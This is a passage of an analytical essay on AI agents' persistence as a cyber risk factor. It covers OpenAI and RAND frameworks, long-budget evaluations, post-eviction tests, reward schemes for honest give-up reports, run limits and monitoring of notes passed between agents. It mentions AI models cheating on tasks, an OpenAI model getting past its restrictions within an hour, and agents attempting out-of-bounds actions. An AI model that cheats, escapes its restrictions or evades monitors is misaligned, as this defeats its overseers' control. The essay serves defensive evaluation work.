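This scale includes time, and therefore persistence. But skill, staff, time and money all rise together from one level to the next, which fits human organizations much better than AI agents. At the price AISI paid for its runs with Opus 4.6, an agent using a million tokens a day could work for more than three years on OC1's $1,000 budget. Such an agent would be as persistent as a state on an amateur's budget, and its skill might fall anywhere between theirs.

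RAND acknowledges that its scale simplifies several factors into one, and invites readers to adjust it for threats that don't fit. A defender could do this by grading an agent separately on skill, time and money. An agent rated OC2 in skill and OC5 in time would require OC2's technical defenses plus logs that go back for years.

The 2024 report also scores how likely a single operation is to succeed, and notes that the overall chance is higher if many attackers try. RAND believes the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 of these operations targeted the same developer, each with an independent 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded.

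The companies' own rules are based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for hacking. Given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

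That description covers skill and autonomy, but it could fit both a model that needs an hour per system and one that needs six months. A model could also fall short in a two-day test and qualify in a two-month one, so the threshold means little unless it specifies how long the model has.

OpenAI has been more explicit about persistence in its other publications. It warned in July that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident advises other organizations not to base their defenses on the limited persistence of human attackers.

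Both ideas could be included in OpenAI's safety rules, which the company is rewriting, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it prepared the new version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is working on a framework for this.

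Rules that apply only at release would miss part of the problem, because OpenAI never intended to release HPIM. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU laws, covers released models and some internal uses where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 provides for risk reports and outside review of them. These reports would be a good place to state how long each test ran and what the agent did when it failed.

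### Testing for persistence

If developers treated persistence as a separate risk factor, they would replace the single score with a curve showing how often a model succeeds with 1 million tokens, 10 million, 100 million and so on. This needn't take much more compute than the longest test, because evaluators can record an agent's progress as it passes each point. An agent that knows its budget may pace itself, however, in which case evaluators would need a separate run for each budget. Developers should also say whether they spent the tokens on one long attempt or several short ones, since McFadyen and colleagues found that this can make a large difference.

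However, long tests are expensive. One attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, using 100 million tokens per attempt at a cost of $85, would cost about $76,000. Extending each attempt to a billion tokens would raise the total to about $760,000 and could delay a release by weeks. A developer could save money by running the longest tests only on models whose success rates are still rising as they use more tokens. OpenAI says tests are most useful when they run for as long as the model will in real use. That is a sensible minimum, but an attacker may run the model for longer.

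Evaluators would also test what happens after a setback. They could let an agent get halfway through a simulated attack, then change the passwords and close the route it used. They would record whether it tried again, how long it took to get back to the same point, and whether it used what it had learned. They could also stop the agent and see what a new one could do with the files the first left behind.

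Testing whether an agent keeps trying after it is evicted requires a defender, either a person or another agent. Defenders don't respond identically every time, which makes models harder to compare. Three evictions, each followed by two days of renewed attempts, would also add six days to an evaluation. Developers would have to keep these tests out of training too, because training on them might teach models to recover from being shut out.

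### Giving up and limiting runs

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, even though many of the tasks may have been impossible. Developers could encourage an agent to give up by rewarding it for honestly reporting that it is stuck. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure 0, and an honest report 0.05. An agent that maximizes its expected points should then stop and report once it estimates its chance of success at below 5%.

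Cheating that works earns one point, just as honest success does. If the agent thinks it has a 30% chance of getting away with cheating, the 0.05 points for an honest report won't persuade it to stop. Raising that reward above 0.3 would, but the agent would then abandon every honest attempt with less than a 30% chance of success. A penalty for cheating works better. If the agent loses 0.4 points whenever someone catches it, cheating is worth 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.4), or 0.02 points on average, which is less than the 0.05 points for an honest report.

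The drawback for useful work is that agents will sometimes give up on tasks they could have done, as they did on ExploitBench. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and that an agent gives up on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will report that 260 tasks are impossible, and 80 of those reports will be wrong. A person who spends five minutes on each report would need nearly 22 hours to check them all, but could send those 80 tasks back. This seems acceptable for work on a company's own systems. An agent's tendency to give up offers no protection against an attacker, who can set the harness to prompt the agent to continue.

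Limiting run length is a cruder measure. If a stuck agent has a constant 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds, 100 runs of 48 hours will produce about as many attempts as 4,800 runs of one hour. A limit helps if the chance rises during a run, or if breaking out takes longer than the limit. In OpenAI's internal test, the model got past its restrictions in an hour, so a one-day limit would not have stopped it.

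Run limits would also rule out some of the most valuable work, such as long mathematical research, unless each agent could leave notes for the next. But those notes can restore much of the persistence the limit was meant to remove. A developer could have a monitor read each note before the next agent sees it, and could also keep agents from leaving messages anywhere else. Developers could also pause runs for human review, but this slows the work. If a monitor wrongly pauses a run after every ten hours of work and the run's owner takes three hours to respond, a 100-hour task takes about 130 hours. OpenAI made the first version of its monitoring deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

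Restricting agents' memory might have fewer drawbacks, since clearing an agent's history often helped in long searches for a better solution. But someone who uses an agent as an assistant for a year would probably miss its memory.

### Would a separate category add anything?

Measuring persistence separately would be unnecessary if skill predicted it well enough. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from a large budget is some evidence that it does. If a developer always tests with a good harness and a large budget, a model's score also already reflects much of its persistence.

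But a strong correlation still allows exceptions. If the correlation between skill and persistence across models were 0.9, models with the same skill would still vary in persistence 44% as much as models in general do. The exceptions may be the models that matter most, because developers can train for persistence directly, as OpenAI did with HPIM. Opus 4.7 is an exception in the other direction, since it quit much sooner than the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

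To decide how long to keep logs and whether to expect an intruder back after an eviction, a defender needs to know how long attackers keep trying, whatever the reason. This would be true even if persistence and skill were perfectly correlated.

Developers could find out fairly cheaply whether persistence needs a separate category by publishing budget curves alongside their usual scores for a year and counting how often a curve would have moved a model into a different risk level. If none did, they could drop the curves and spend the money on harder tests of skill.
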